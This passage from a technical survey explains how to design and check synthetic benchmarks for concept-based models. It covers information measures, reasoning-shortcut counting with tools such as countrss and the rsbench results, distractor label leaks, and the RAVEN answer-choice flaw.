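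Mutual information is the right choice for checking the rule itself, since a concept's relevance should not depend on the weakness of one kind of model. Usable information is better for testing whether a particular architecture can benefit from a concept. For example, it would show before training that a linear label predictor is unsuited to exclusive-or. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a model's internal representations can likewise hold a lot of information about a label in a form too nonlinear for a simple predictor to use. It also describes a conditional version of usable information, which measures what one variable adds beyond another for a chosen family of predictors.

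Usable information is also more practical for images, because mutual information is very hard to estimate from thousands of pixels. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated reliably if the family is not too complex and its log-probabilities are bounded. Halving the error typically takes four times as many examples. To estimate usable information, the builder trains one model with the concept and one without it, then compares their average log loss on new examples.

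The same comparison works for a single example, where the result can be negative, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes. Suppose a robot with a score of −0.5 is labeled Glorp by chance. A model with no information would give "Glorp" a probability of 50%, while a model that knows the robot's parts would give it 11%, so the result for this example is −2.2 bits. Listing the examples with the most negative results is therefore a quick way to find labels that go against the rule.

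### Whether the list is complete

Testing each concept separately doesn't show whether the list as a whole is sufficient. A builder can check this by comparing how much uncertainty about the label remains given the listed concepts and given every feature in the rule. The robots' balanced rule uses eight parts, but the list omits the elbows:

| What the predictor knows | Uncertainty left | Best accuracy |
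|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 bit | 50% |
| seven listed concepts | 0.157 bits | 93.0% |
| all eight parts | 0.042 bits | 99.1% |

The missing elbows account for the 0.115-bit difference between the last two rows. The remaining 0.042 bits come from randomness in the labels, which no list of concepts could remove. A builder who compared the seven concepts with perfect certainty about the label would therefore overstate how much information the list lacks.

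A gap in the list also changes how much the remaining concepts add to accuracy. Removing the knees from the full list of eight parts lowers accuracy by 7.8 points, compared with the 1.7 points found earlier for the list without elbows. The elbows depend on the knees even more, adding 6.1 points when the knees are known and nothing when they aren't. Skirzyński and colleagues came close to measuring the smaller figure for the knees when they forced a CBM to give the knees no weight, and its training accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.5%. From that result alone, someone might conclude that the knees hardly matter to the rule.

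Espinosa Zarlenga's criterion, which tests whether the input X adds information about the label beyond the listed concepts, can give a different answer. If the picture is too small to show the elbows, X adds nothing, and the list counts as complete even though it lacks a part that the rule uses. If a distractor in the picture leaks the label, X adds information, and the list counts as incomplete even if it contains every part that the rule uses. The builder of a synthetic benchmark can calculate both versions and see which problem is present.

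Completeness also depends on which examples occur. On robots with the six foot subtypes seen in training, the annotators' list and the list with a single concept for pointy feet both leave 0.157 bits of uncertainty about the label. On robots with one of the four unseen subtypes, the annotators' list leaves 0.55 bits, an increase that testing only on training data would miss.

Knowing how well a list of concepts can predict the label also helps to detect models that use other information. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) describes a comparison between CBMs with only one concept and an oracle that predicts the label from that concept's true value. CBMs that learned the concept and the label together made much smaller errors than the oracle, so they must have used more than the concept. An oracle for real data has to be trained and may predict poorly, but for the tile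 we know in advance that no model using only the true value of "striped" can exceed 62.5% accuracy.

### Scoring concepts without concept labels

In many recent CBMs, which have no concept labels, a language model proposes the concepts and a vision-language model assigns their values by scoring how well each concept's text matches the image. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) shows that label accuracy is no evidence that such concepts are relevant. When both the concept layer and the label predictor are linear, they are equivalent to a single linear map from image features to labels. CBMs of this kind scored above 85% on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with random strings such as "yeoxs" as their concepts. With a nonlinear step in the concept layer, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

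Tapli and colleagues therefore propose a score, part of the CBM-Suite toolkit, that rates a concept list before training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts that match it best, turn the standardised match scores into shares that add up to 1, and calculate the entropy of these shares. A low entropy means a few concepts stand out, which they take as a sign of relevance. A second version first averages the match scores over all images of a class, so it reflects what is typical of the class.

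The scores use natural logarithms, so the maximum for 100 concepts is ln 100 = 4.61. With the vision-language model SAIL, concepts written for ImageNet100 scored 3.66, terms from Roman law 4.50 and random strings 4.57. A score of 3.66 corresponds to about 39 equally strong concepts per image, and 4.57 to about 96.

The separation is much less reliable with other models. The supplementary results of Tapli and colleagues contradict their claim that relevant concepts score best across all datasets and models. In the version that ignores classes, Roman law scored better than the relevant concepts in 4 of 12 comparisons. With CLIP, the most widely used of the four models, the CUB bird attributes scored 4.46 and Roman law scored 4.42.

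Another of their tests is also hard to interpret. They mixed bird attributes with random strings, which made up a quarter of the list, and removed the concepts whose removal lowered the entropy most. Random strings made up 17.9% of the removed concepts, compared with 13.7% when they removed concepts blindly. But about 25% of the concepts removed blindly should be random strings, so either the description or the figures must be wrong.

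Even when it works, the score measures how concentrated the matches are, not how much information the concepts carry about the label. In the version that ignores classes, a concept such as "snow" could stand out in half of the images and lower the entropy without being related to any class. The class version fails when the label is an exclusive-or of the concepts. Each concept is then present in half of the positive examples and half of the negative ones, so the class averages are flat and the entropy is at its maximum. This is the worst possible score, even though the concepts together determine the label completely. A builder who has the true concept values should calculate the information directly. The score is meant for people who don't have those values, and a synthetic benchmark would be a good place to test how often it misleads them.

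### The absence of a pattern

A yes-or-no concept and its negation carry the same information about the label. "Border" and "no border" each give 0.049 bits, so a list that contains one gains nothing from adding the other. This changes when a benchmark also records where in the input a concept is located.

*CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) presents a method that finds the patterns a neural network has learned from time series, such as vibration measurements. The paper tests the method on synthetic signals of 400 time steps with squares, triangles or half-circles inserted, each 40 steps long. A mask records which steps each shape occupies. In some datasets, one class contains a square and the other contains only the noisy background.

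A network can solve this task by detecting either the square or its absence. If the benchmark listed only the square, a method that correctly reported "no square here" would seem to have found something irrelevant. Holzapfel and colleagues therefore treat the absence of each shape as a separate pattern, with a mask that covers the steps where the shape is missing.

Counting absences as concepts makes the scoring fairer but also more lenient. Holzapfel and colleagues measure alignment as the share of a method's highlighting that falls inside the correct mask. In a signal with one square, highlighting spread evenly over all 400 steps puts 10% of its weight on the square and 90% on its absence, so it averages 50% without locating anything. On the dataset with squares in one class and nothing in the other, the older method MultiVISION scored 0.60, although Holzapfel and colleagues saw no coherent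 pattern in the concepts it extracted from a similar dataset. The best method scored 0.81. A builder who adds absences to a benchmark should publish the score for even highlighting alongside the results, so that readers don't mistake 0.60 for partial success.

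## Checking whether the labels pin down the concepts

A model trained only on labels may attach the wrong meanings to its concepts, even when every concept in the rule carries information about the label. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Both concepts are informative, because each decides the label when the other is absent. But a model that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light still stops whenever it should, so its predictions match every training label.

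The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts under another rule. For example, an ambulance may ignore red lights in an emergency, so if the model drives one and classifies a pedestrian as a red light, it will not stop.

Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a way of predicting concepts that fits the training labels as well as any model can but differs from the true concepts. More examples of the same kind can't remove a shortcut, because it already predicts their labels correctly. Shortcuts mainly affect models that learn concepts from labels, with few or no concept values to train on. Many of these are neuro-symbolic models, in which a neural network predicts the concepts and a reasoning component applies a rule that the builder supplies.

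### The counting theorem

Marconato and colleagues prove that a builder can count the shortcuts of a task before training anything. The theorem needs two assumptions:

- **Invertibility:** the input always reveals the value of every concept.
- **Determinism:** the rule gives each concept vector exactly one label.

Consider a detector that treats all inputs with the same concept vector alike. Its behaviour amounts to a map α, a table that lists which concept vector the model reports for each true one. Write β for the labelling rule. The detector gets every training label right when

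β(α(c)) = β(c) for every concept vector c in the support.

The theorem states that the number of deterministic solutions equals the number of maps α that meet this condition. The map that reports every concept correctly always meets it, so the count is at least one. A count above one means that shortcuts exist.

When the support contains every combination of concept values, the maps that preserve the labels are easy to count by hand. Each concept vector can go to any vector with the same label, independently of the others. Under exclusive-or with two concepts, 00 and 11 have label 0, while 01 and 10 have label 1. Each of the four vectors can therefore go to two vectors, so 2⁴ = 16 of the 4⁴ = 256 possible maps preserve the labels. One of the 16 is correct, and the other 15 are shortcuts.

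Bortolotti and colleagues give a closed formula for this count in the appendix to their rsbench paper. Read literally, it gives 256 for two-bit exclusive-or, which is the number of all possible maps. That can't be right, because some maps don't fit the labels. For example, a model that always reports 00 would give the label 0 even to examples whose label is 1. The formula raises the number of vectors with a given label to the power of itself. It should multiply these powers once per label, but it multiplies them once per concept vector, so a builder should use the theorem instead.

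The tile has three positive concept vectors and five negative ones, so 3³ × 5⁵ = 27 × 3,125 = 84,375 of the 8⁸ (about 16.8 million) possible maps between concept vectors preserve the label. Most of them are strange. For example, one maps every negative tile to a plain square and every positive tile to a striped triangle without a border, which reduces the concepts to a copy of the label.

Many networks can't learn such maps, because separate parts of the network detect separate concepts. Suppose each learned concept can depend on at most one true concept, which it may copy, reverse or ignore. Ignoring a true concept altogether would produce errors, because the label depends on all three. Reversing one would too, because adding a triangle, stripes or a border never turns a positive tile negative. The only maps left are the correct one and one that swaps stripes and border.

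Missing combinations make the problem worse. If every bordered tile is also striped, two of the eight vectors never occur, and α can map each of them to any of the eight. The unrestricted count rises to 3² × 5⁴ × 8² = 360,000, and the restricted count rises from 2 to 12 because the rule now behaves like c1 AND c2. A model could classify stripes as "triangle" and triangles as "striped" with no training errors.

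The theorem counts only deterministic maps that ignore style, but a network could apply one map to red tiles and another to blue ones and still fit every label. If two deterministic solutions exist, the labels also fit infinitely many probabilistic mixtures of them, although some model designs can't express every mixture. The count is best used to check whether a wrong map can also fit the labels, since it doesn't give the probability that training will end in a shortcut.

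The assumptions also exclude some benchmarks. The robots' balanced rule is random, which violates determinism, and their knees may be impossible to read at low resolution, which would violate invertibility. Some shortcuts are still easy to find. Five robot parts each add six points to the score, so a model can exchange them in 5! = 120 ways without changing any label's probability. On Sudoku boards, a model could shuffle all 27 concepts, since the label depends only on whether all of them are true. This is harmless for a CBM trained on correct values of each concept, but training on labels alone would not favor one arrangement over another.

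### Ways to reduce the count

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four factors: the rule, the support, the training objective and the architecture. Changing any of them can rule out maps. Their remedies include training on several tasks that share the same concepts, supplying some concept values, and having the model reconstruct the input from its predicted concepts. The tile shows how much each one can achieve when all eight combinations occur:

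| Added requirement | Maps that fit |
|---|---|
| none | 84,375 |
| also predict a second label, c1 AND c2 | 12,500 |
| reconstruct the input, so different vectors stay different | 720 |
| report stripes correctly on every tile | 432 |
| each learned concept depends on at most one true concept | 2 |
| the same, plus the second label | 1 |

Reconstruction prevents a model from merging concept vectors, because it could not reconstruct two different tiles from the same vector. But the model can still rearrange the three positive vectors among themselves in 3! ways and the five negative ones in 5! ways. The second label helps because it depends on stripes and border in different ways, and it removes the last shortcut when the concepts have separate detectors.

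These remedies are not equally easy to apply. A synthetic benchmark can supply a second label without extra annotation, since the program that generates the data already has the concept values, but that label may not exist for the real task that the benchmark imitates. Separate detectors are natural for a row of digits but much harder to arrange for a traffic scene. Bortolotti and colleagues regard concept supervision as the only general remedy certain to work.

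Sometimes the labels pin down the concepts without any concept values. Suppose a model adds two handwritten digits, reads each one separately, and sees all 100 pairs in training. If it reads some digit in the first position t too high, it must read every digit in the second position t too low to keep the sums correct. It must then read every digit in the first position t too high as well. The model can't read a zero as less than zero in either position, so t has to be 0 and it must read every digit correctly.

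### Counting with a solver

Listing maps by hand soon becomes impossible. With ten yes-or-no concepts, there are 1,024 concept vectors and 1,024¹⁰²⁴ maps. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore wrote countrss, a program that turns the search for shortcuts into a logical formula and has a solver count the solutions. It works as follows:

1. Write each concept as a row of bits, one for each possible value, with a 1 at the actual value.
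2. Introduce an unknown table O that records which learned concept depends on which true concept, and an unknown table A that records how true values turn into learned ones. Require the two tables to agree.
3. Require each true value to turn into exactly one learned value. Several true values may turn into the same one.
4. For each concept vector in the training data, use A to compute the vector that the model would report.
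5. Apply the labelling rule to the reported vector, and require the result to equal the true label.
6. Add any restrictions on the architecture, for example that each learned concept depends on a different true concept.
7. Give the whole formula to a model counter, a program that counts the ways to fill in the unknowns so that the formula is true.

If countrss returns a number above one, the task has shortcuts. The count can be exact or, for larger tasks, approximate. According to Bortolotti and colleagues, countrss works for every rsbench task except BDD-OIA, which consists of real dashcam images and doesn't meet the assumptions.

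They demonstrate it on MNLogic tasks with three handwritten digits:

| Training data | AND | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| all eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
| one example with label 1 | 48 | 192 |
| one example with label 0 | 336 | 192 |

These numbers match a setting in which the three learned concepts pair up with the three true ones, which can happen in 3! = 6 ways. Each learned concept can copy its true concept, reverse it, always be 0 or always be 1. That makes 4³ = 64 options for each pairing and 384 candidates in total.

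With all the data, AND requires every learned concept to copy its partner, which leaves one option for each pairing, or 6 in total. Exclusive-or with three concepts gives label 1 when an odd number of them are present. No learned concept can be constant, because the label depends on all three. Reversing one concept changes every label, but reversing two leaves the labels correct because the changes cancel. The model can therefore reverse no concepts or any two of the three, which gives 1 + 3 = 4 options for each pairing and 24 in total.

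A single example excludes far less. For any example, two of the four options make a learned concept 1 and two make it 0, so each of the eight possible reports comes from 2³ = 8 of the 64 combinations. AND gives label 1 only for the report 111, which leaves 6 × 8 = 48 possibilities. It gives label 0 for the other seven reports, which leaves 6 × 7 × 8 = 336. Exclusive-or gives each label for four reports, so either label leaves 6 × 4 × 8 = 192.

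The counts include the intended solution, although Bortolotti and colleagues call all of them reasoning shortcuts. AND with complete data therefore has five shortcuts, and exclusive-or has 23. The counts for one example also include some maps more than once. When a learned concept is always 0, pairing it with a different true concept doesn't change the map, but the solver counts each pairing separately. Without these duplicates, the counts would be 34 and 238 for AND and 136 for exclusive-or.

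All five shortcuts for AND involve mixing up the positions of the digits. A model that reads each digit from its own part of the picture can't do this, so it has no shortcuts for AND and three for three-bit exclusive-or. If the model also uses the same detector for every digit, it can only reverse all the digits or none. Reversing all three changes the exclusive-or label, which eliminates the three remaining shortcuts. With four digits, reversing all of them leaves the label unchanged, so one shortcut remains. A published count is therefore meaningful only together with the architecture it assumes.

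### The rsbench experiments of 2024

Whether real networks learn these shortcuts is a separate question. Bortolotti and colleagues trained five kinds of model on three tasks, with ten runs each:

- DeepProbLog applies the given rule to a network's concept probabilities, using probabilistic logic.
- Logic Tensor Networks do the same with fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true.
- A CBM learns a linear label predictor. It also received concept values for a few concepts, in 20 to about 700 examples depending on the task.
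- An ordinary neural network predicts the label directly.
- A similar network starts from CLIP's image features.

The first task is MNAdd-EvenOdd, the digit sums whose training pairs never mix even and odd. In the second, Kand-Logic, the model judges whether several pictures of coloured shapes follow the same pattern, such as all shapes having different colours. The third is SDD-OIA, which uses rendered traffic scenes.

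The researchers scored labels and concepts with F1, which is high only if a model finds most occurrences of a value and is usually right when it reports it. A perfect score is 1. Each cell gives the label score, then the concept score:

| Model | Digit sums | Kand-Logic | Traffic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.46 |
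| CBM | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.61 |
| Ordinary network | 0.57 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.44 |
| CLIP features | 0.62 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.43 |

DeepProbLog's result on digit sums is the clearest case of a shortcut, because the model got nearly all the sums right while misreading almost every digit. The low concept scores elsewhere are harder to interpret. A shortcut has to fit the labels, so a model with a label score of 0.57 may instead have failed to learn the task. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the CBM's label score of 0.36 on Kand-Logic to its linear label predictor, which is too simple for the rule.

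The concept scores of the last two models are also less reliable. These models have no concept layer, so the researchers trained linear probes on their internal activations. They acknowledge that such probes can miss concepts that a network represents nonlinearly.

Another measure, concept collapse, is the share of concept values that a model never predicts. If a model uses only four of the ten digits, its collapse is 0.6. DeepProbLog scored 0.61 on digit sums, so it had merged many digits. A model with low collapse can still have incorrect concepts, because a model that swaps two values still uses both. On Kand-Logic, Logic Tensor Networks had no collapse but a concept score of only 0.35.

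In a smaller experiment on four-bit exclusive-or, DeepProbLog reached 99% label accuracy and 51% concept accuracy. Each digit had its own detector, so the model could reverse any even number of digits without changing the label. Six of the eight ways to do this reverse exactly two digits, which makes half of the concepts wrong. Concept accuracy varied by only about 6 points across five runs, which suggests that none found the intended solution.

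The ambulance test then changed the rules for the traffic scenes, so that the vehicle could cross red lights in an emergency. Label scores fell for all five models:

| Model | Original rules | Ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| CBM | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| CLIP features | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The two models that take a rule from the builder show the drop one would expect if they had confused concepts that the old rules treated alike. An ordinary network has no separate rule to swap, so its much larger drop may have little to do with concepts.

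### Learning the rule as well

The theorem assumes that the model has the correct rule. A CBM usually has to learn the rule, and then the labels determine even less about the concepts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) extends countrss to joint reasoning shortcuts, in which the model gets both the concepts and the rule wrong in ways that compensate for each other.

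On the tile, a CBM with separate detectors could reverse "striped" and learn a negative weight for it without changing any labels. It could also swap any of the three concepts and reorder the weights to match. That gives 3! × 2³ = 48 combinations of concept map and rule that fit every label, compared with two when the rule is fixed. In all 48, each output still corresponds to one property, so a person could work out what it means by looking at some examples. If detectors can mix concepts, about 4.6 million combinations with a linear rule fit the labels, and in many of them no output corresponds to any single property.

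In the same work, the researchers studied a task where the label is whether the sum of two digits is odd or even. The models tended to merge digits, which the researchers take as a hint that training favours simple solutions. A model can solve this task by reading every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1. Distinguishing all ten digits, as intended, does not improve label accuracy.

### Proving that there is no shortcut

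To show that the labels determine the concepts, a builder needs to prove that only one reading of the symbols satisfies the constraints, which doesn't require an exact count of the readings that do. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, use a program that first checks that the intended reading satisfies every constraint, then excludes it and searches for another. If the search finds none, the labels pin down the concepts.

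In one example, four unknown symbols stand for the digits 0 to 3. The first and fourth add up to 3, and so do the second and third. If each symbol stands for a different digit, there are four choices for the first symbol and then two for the second, so eight assignments of digits to symbols satisfy both sums.

Takemura and colleagues show that checking whether any two values can swap places, as stripes and border can, is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose three symbols stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the symbol before it, with 0 following 2. The readings (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all fit. Swapping two values in any of them breaks a constraint, so a builder who tested only swaps would miss the shortcuts (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1).

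Their main analysis considers only one-to-one readings, in which different symbols have different values. This can hide shortcuts. In their version of the MNAdd-Half task, training contains four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two fix the readings of 0 and 1. If the model may report any digit from 0 to 4, the other two sums allow three readings:

| Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 |
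|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |

The second reading gives 2 and 4 the same value, and the third gives 1 and 3 the same value. If the model is not allowed to merge digits in this way, only the correct reading is left and the task passes. But networks do merge digits, as the collapse scores on rsbench show. Takemura and colleagues' program can also search for readings that merge values, and a builder should use that setting unless the model's design rules out merging.

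Searching for shortcuts can be slow. A proposed shortcut is easy to verify, but proving that none exists is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every task. Counting all the shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. In practice, solvers handle many large formulas well, and a builder can choose a smaller rule when a solver struggles.

When the search finds a shortcut, a simple repair is to pick a symbol to which the shortcut assigns the wrong value, give the model the correct one, and search again. Each round removes at least one shortcut. In the example with four symbols, revealing that the first is 0 leaves two of the eight readings, and revealing the second leaves one. No strategy could guarantee success with a single value, because four possible outcomes can't distinguish eight readings. In general, with k shortcuts and r possible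 values, a builder needs at least log_r(k + 1) concept values, rounded up. Takemura and colleagues prove that finding the smallest repair is also hard in general, at least when one addition may fix several symbols at once.

### Changing the model

Other recent work keeps the ambiguous labels and changes the model. *Right for the Right Reasons* uses prototypes, which are reference points in a network's internal representation, one for each concept value. The network identifies a concept by comparing an input with these prototypes. The paper's own count of shortcuts is lower, but it also assumes that inputs with different concept values stay apart in that representation. A builder who wants to rely on the lower count has to check that a trained network meets this condition.

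Another approach is to build models that represent the ambiguity. If the labels can't distinguish pedestrians from red lights, a model's output should show uncertainty about which one is present. Takemura and colleagues cite a 2025 result by van Krieken and colleagues that treating the concept probabilities as independent of one another, as many neuro-symbolic models do, prevents this.

Two-bit exclusive-or shows why that is a problem. When the label is 1, the concepts are either 01 or 10, so a well-calibrated model would give each combination a probability of 50%. A model that predicts the concepts independently can only approximate this by giving each concept a 50% chance of being 1. All four combinations then have a probability of 25%, including 00 and 11, which have the wrong label. Training penalises this uncertainty and pushes the model to put all the probability on either 01 or 10,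 even though the data don't support one over the other.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) is a longer introduction to this field that compares the available remedies and discusses how awareness can support them. Awareness is easy to test on a synthetic benchmark because the builder knows which concepts the labels don't pin down, and a good model should be uncertain about exactly those concepts.

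### Listing every acceptable answer

A builder may also leave a task ambiguous on purpose, to see whether a model notices. The benchmark then needs a complete list of acceptable answers, or it will mark valid alternatives as mistakes. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes such lists for three sets of problems. Language models propose causal graphs that explain the effects of interventions, stacks of blocks that match a view from above, or logical formulas that explain genetic observations.

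The blocks example shows how a benchmark builder can keep the list of possible arrangements complete. If the view from above shows three occupied squares, and each stack is one to three blocks high, there are 3³ = 27 arrangements. A program can generate them all and check any proposal against the list.

Chen and colleagues usually ask for as many proposals as there are correct answers. They measure validity, the share of proposals that fit the observations; uniqueness, the share that don't repeat an earlier proposal; and recovery, the share of all correct answers that the model finds. On larger problems, with 160 causal graphs or 125 block arrangements to find, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 gave only valid answers, so a test that asked for one valid answer would have given all three full marks. But they found only 58 to 72% of the graphs and 65 to 79% of the arrangements.

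Chen and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to models repeating a few favoured answers. But a program that drew 160 times from 160 answers, with equal probability and no memory of earlier draws, would find about 63% of them on average, and five of the six recovery scores are above that level. The models could do better than this because the procedure shows them their earlier proposals. The scores show that the models failed to avoid repeats, but are weak evidence that the models are strongly biased towards certain answers.

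Observations also differ in how many hypotheses they exclude. In a case based on real yeast data, Chen and colleagues listed the logical rules that fit experiments in which researchers had removed one or two of six genes. Removing one particular pair was lethal, although removing either gene alone was not, and that double removal narrowed the list far more than any other experiment. In the tile example, a single striped triangle with known concept values is enough to expose a swap of stripes and border, but only if it has no border, because the swap changes nothing when both are present.

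### Examples that leave the rule open

Ambiguity can also arise when a solver has to infer the rule from a few examples. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) generates puzzles in which a solver sees three pairs of coloured grids, works out how each input became its output, and applies the same change to ten new grids. Each puzzle illustrates one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "count". A program combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action, and each concept restricts which combinations the program may use.

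Suppose the rule is to recolour the object inside a box, and in all three examples that object is also the highest. "Recolour the highest object" fits equally well, and a solver who chooses it has made no mistake. The generator reduces this risk by requiring the examples to vary in relevant properties, such as the number or orientation of objects. A reviewer still found that 6.2% of the 1,600 puzzles had ambiguous examples or an inconsistently applied rule. After corrections, a second review found four faulty puzzles, which the researchers also revised.

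Two puzzles can also follow the same rule under different concept names, which makes the concept label arbitrary. To find such duplicates, Mondorf and colleagues ran each puzzle's program on the other puzzle's input grids, and counted the two as duplicates if each program reproduced all of the other's outputs. This test flags every pair of programs that do the same thing, but it may also flag different programs that happen to agree on every grid tested. The researchers found five pairs, or 10 of the 1,600 puzzles, and replaced them.

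An annotator also named the concept behind each puzzle without seeing the intended answer, and chose the intended concept for 1,548 puzzles (96.75%). "Complete shape" caused the most disagreement, with 8% of its puzzles labelled "other". This is good evidence that the concepts are recognisable, although it comes from one person who had the list of 16 names. It doesn't show that the examples exclude every other rule, because someone can recognise "inside and outside" in a puzzle without noticing that "highest object" would also work.

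## Checking that distractors carry no label signal

A model can also predict labels correctly without detecting the right concepts if a distractor reveals the labels. A builder therefore has to check that distractors, such as a tile's colour, carry no label signal. "No label signal" can mean two things, and a benchmark can satisfy one meaning without satisfying the other.

### Independence and conditional independence

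For a distractor d, a concept vector c and a label Y:

- Independence, I(d; Y) = 0, means that d doesn't help to predict the label for someone who knows nothing else about the example.
- Conditional independence, I(d; Y | c) = 0, means that d doesn't help someone who already knows every concept.

Suppose the tile program stops tossing a coin for the colour. It paints 90% of striped tiles red and 90% of plain tiles blue, and gives the remaining tiles the other colour. Conditional independence still holds, because the program computes the label from the three concepts alone. Independence fails, because half of striped tiles are positive but only a quarter of plain ones are:

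- P(positive | red) = 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 47.5%
- P(positive | blue) = 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 1/4 = 27.5%

This leak lets a model do well without learning what stripes look like. The stripes decide the label for only a quarter of tiles, and a model that treats red as "striped" gets a tenth of those wrong. Its accuracy is therefore 97.5%, while a model that uses neither stripes nor colour can reach at most 87.5%. Someone who saw a score of 97.5% would probably conclude that the model had learned all three concepts.

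Conditional independence of distractors and label, given the concepts, is a weak standard for a benchmark with a deterministic rule. If the concept list is complete, the concepts already determine the label, so no distractor can add information. The benchmark would pass even if every positive tile were red and every negative tile blue. The builder therefore has to test whether the distractors are independent of the label without conditioning on the concepts.

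Noisy labels can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the label records only whether a tile shows a triangle, but the program flips it on a random 10% of tiles, and a bug paints the flipped tiles red and all others blue. Half of the red tiles and half of the blue tiles are positive, so colour alone gives 0 bits about the label. But anyone who knows both shape and colour can tell which labels the program flipped, and so can predict the label of every tile. Once the shape is known, colour adds 0.47 bits. If labels are noisy, the builder should test whether each distractor is independent of the label, both on its own and once the latent concepts are known.

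### Why accuracy can miss a leak

When colour follows the stripes, fewer than half of the tiles of either colour are positive, so the best classifier that sees only the colour always answers "negative". It is right for 62.5% of tiles, which is the same accuracy as answering "negative" every time without seeing the colour, so this score would not reveal the leak however many tiles were tested.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does reveal it. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Half of all tiles are red, so:

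- P(red | positive) = 0.475 × 0.5 / 0.375 = 63.3%
- P(red | negative) = 0.525 × 0.5 / 0.625 = 42.0%

A classifier that scores red above blue ranks the pair correctly when the positive tile is red and the negative one is blue, which happens with probability 0.633 × 0.58 = 0.367. The two tiles have the same colour with probability 0.633 × 0.42 + 0.367 × 0.58 = 0.479. The AUC is 0.367 + 0.479/2, or about 0.61.

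The leak is also visible in the mutual information between colour and label. The label's entropy is 0.954 bits overall. Within a single colour it is 0.998 bits for red tiles and 0.849 bits for blue ones, or 0.923 on average, so knowing the colour gives about 0.03 bits of information about the label.

Accuracy becomes useful again if the builder tests on equal numbers of positive and negative tiles. Answering "positive" for red tiles and "negative" for blue tiles is then correct for (63.3% + 58.0%)/2 = 60.7% of tiles, compared with 50% for guessing. When all labels are equally common, any leak raises the best attainable accuracy above the guessing rate.

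### How leaks enter a dataset

The colour of the tiles carries label signal because the program samples it together with an informative concept. Likewise, the four concepts that Mirhaji and colleagues leave out of all their rules are free of it only if their values don't depend on the concepts the rules use. Label-first sampling adds a more direct risk, since the program may give a distractor's values different probabilities for different labels.

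Rejecting examples can make a distractor predict the label even when the original draws were independent. Suppose the tile program tosses a fair coin for the colour again, but borders are hard to see on blue, so a quality check discards half of the bordered blue tiles. A third of the remaining blue tiles have a border, compared with half of the red ones. The share of positive tiles stays at 37.5% for red but falls to 33.3% for blue. The builder can prevent this by redrawing the border more clearly, or by discarding the red version of a tile whenever the blue version fails.

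Rendering leaks the label when the program renders examples differently depending on their label. Sui and colleagues' account-access data leak it explicitly, through an offset shared by all inputs with the same label. In Wu and colleagues' AXBENCH, only the positive training texts come from GPT-4o-mini, so a detector could learn to recognise its style instead of the concept. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the hard negatives in the test data, which offers some protection because a detector that relied on its style would wrongly flag them. Having one model write both kinds of training text would remove this difference.

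Small datasets contain leaks by chance. Among 100 tiles coloured red or blue at random, the share of positives typically differs between the two colours by about 10 percentage points. A model can learn this difference from the training file, although it won't hold in new tiles.

### Answer choices that gave away the answer

In multiple-choice tasks, the wrong answers can also reveal the right one. The best-known case is RAVEN, a dataset of visual puzzles that Chi Zhang and colleagues published in 2019. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of panels with the last one missing. The shapes in each row follow rules, such as increasing in size from left to right. The model picks the missing panel from eight choices, so random guessing is right 12.5% of the time.

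The generator made each wrong choice by changing one attribute of the correct panel. Suppose the correct panel shows a large, dark triangle. Three wrong choices have another shape, two have another size and two have another shade. Five of the eight choices are then triangles, six are large and six are dark. Only the correct panel has the most common shape, size and shade, so a model can find it without using the grid.

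Sheng Hu and colleagues described this flaw in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2021). They trained networks on the eight choices alone, and these did far better than guessing. Their repaired dataset, I-RAVEN, uses the same kind of grids but builds the choices differently:

1. Start with the correct panel, pick an attribute, and add a copy with a different value. This gives two choices.
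2. Pick a second attribute and copy both choices with a different value for it. This gives four choices.
3. Do the same with a third attribute. This gives eight choices.

Each of the three attributes now has two values, each appearing in four of the eight choices, so no choice is more typical than the others. The accuracy of networks that saw only the choices fell to roughly chance.

The repair doesn't make the puzzles harder for a model that uses the grid. A model that works out only the correct shape has four choices left on I-RAVEN, compared with five in the RAVEN example above. If it also works out the size, it has two left instead of three. A model that scores much lower on I-RAVEN than on RAVEN was therefore probably using the choices.

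### Logic problems with countless cues

RAVEN's leak came from one design decision, so one new procedure could remove it, but the leaks in SimpleLogic follow from the logic itself. SimpleLogic is a set of logic problems in plain English that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) created in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* to test whether a language model can learn to reason from examples.

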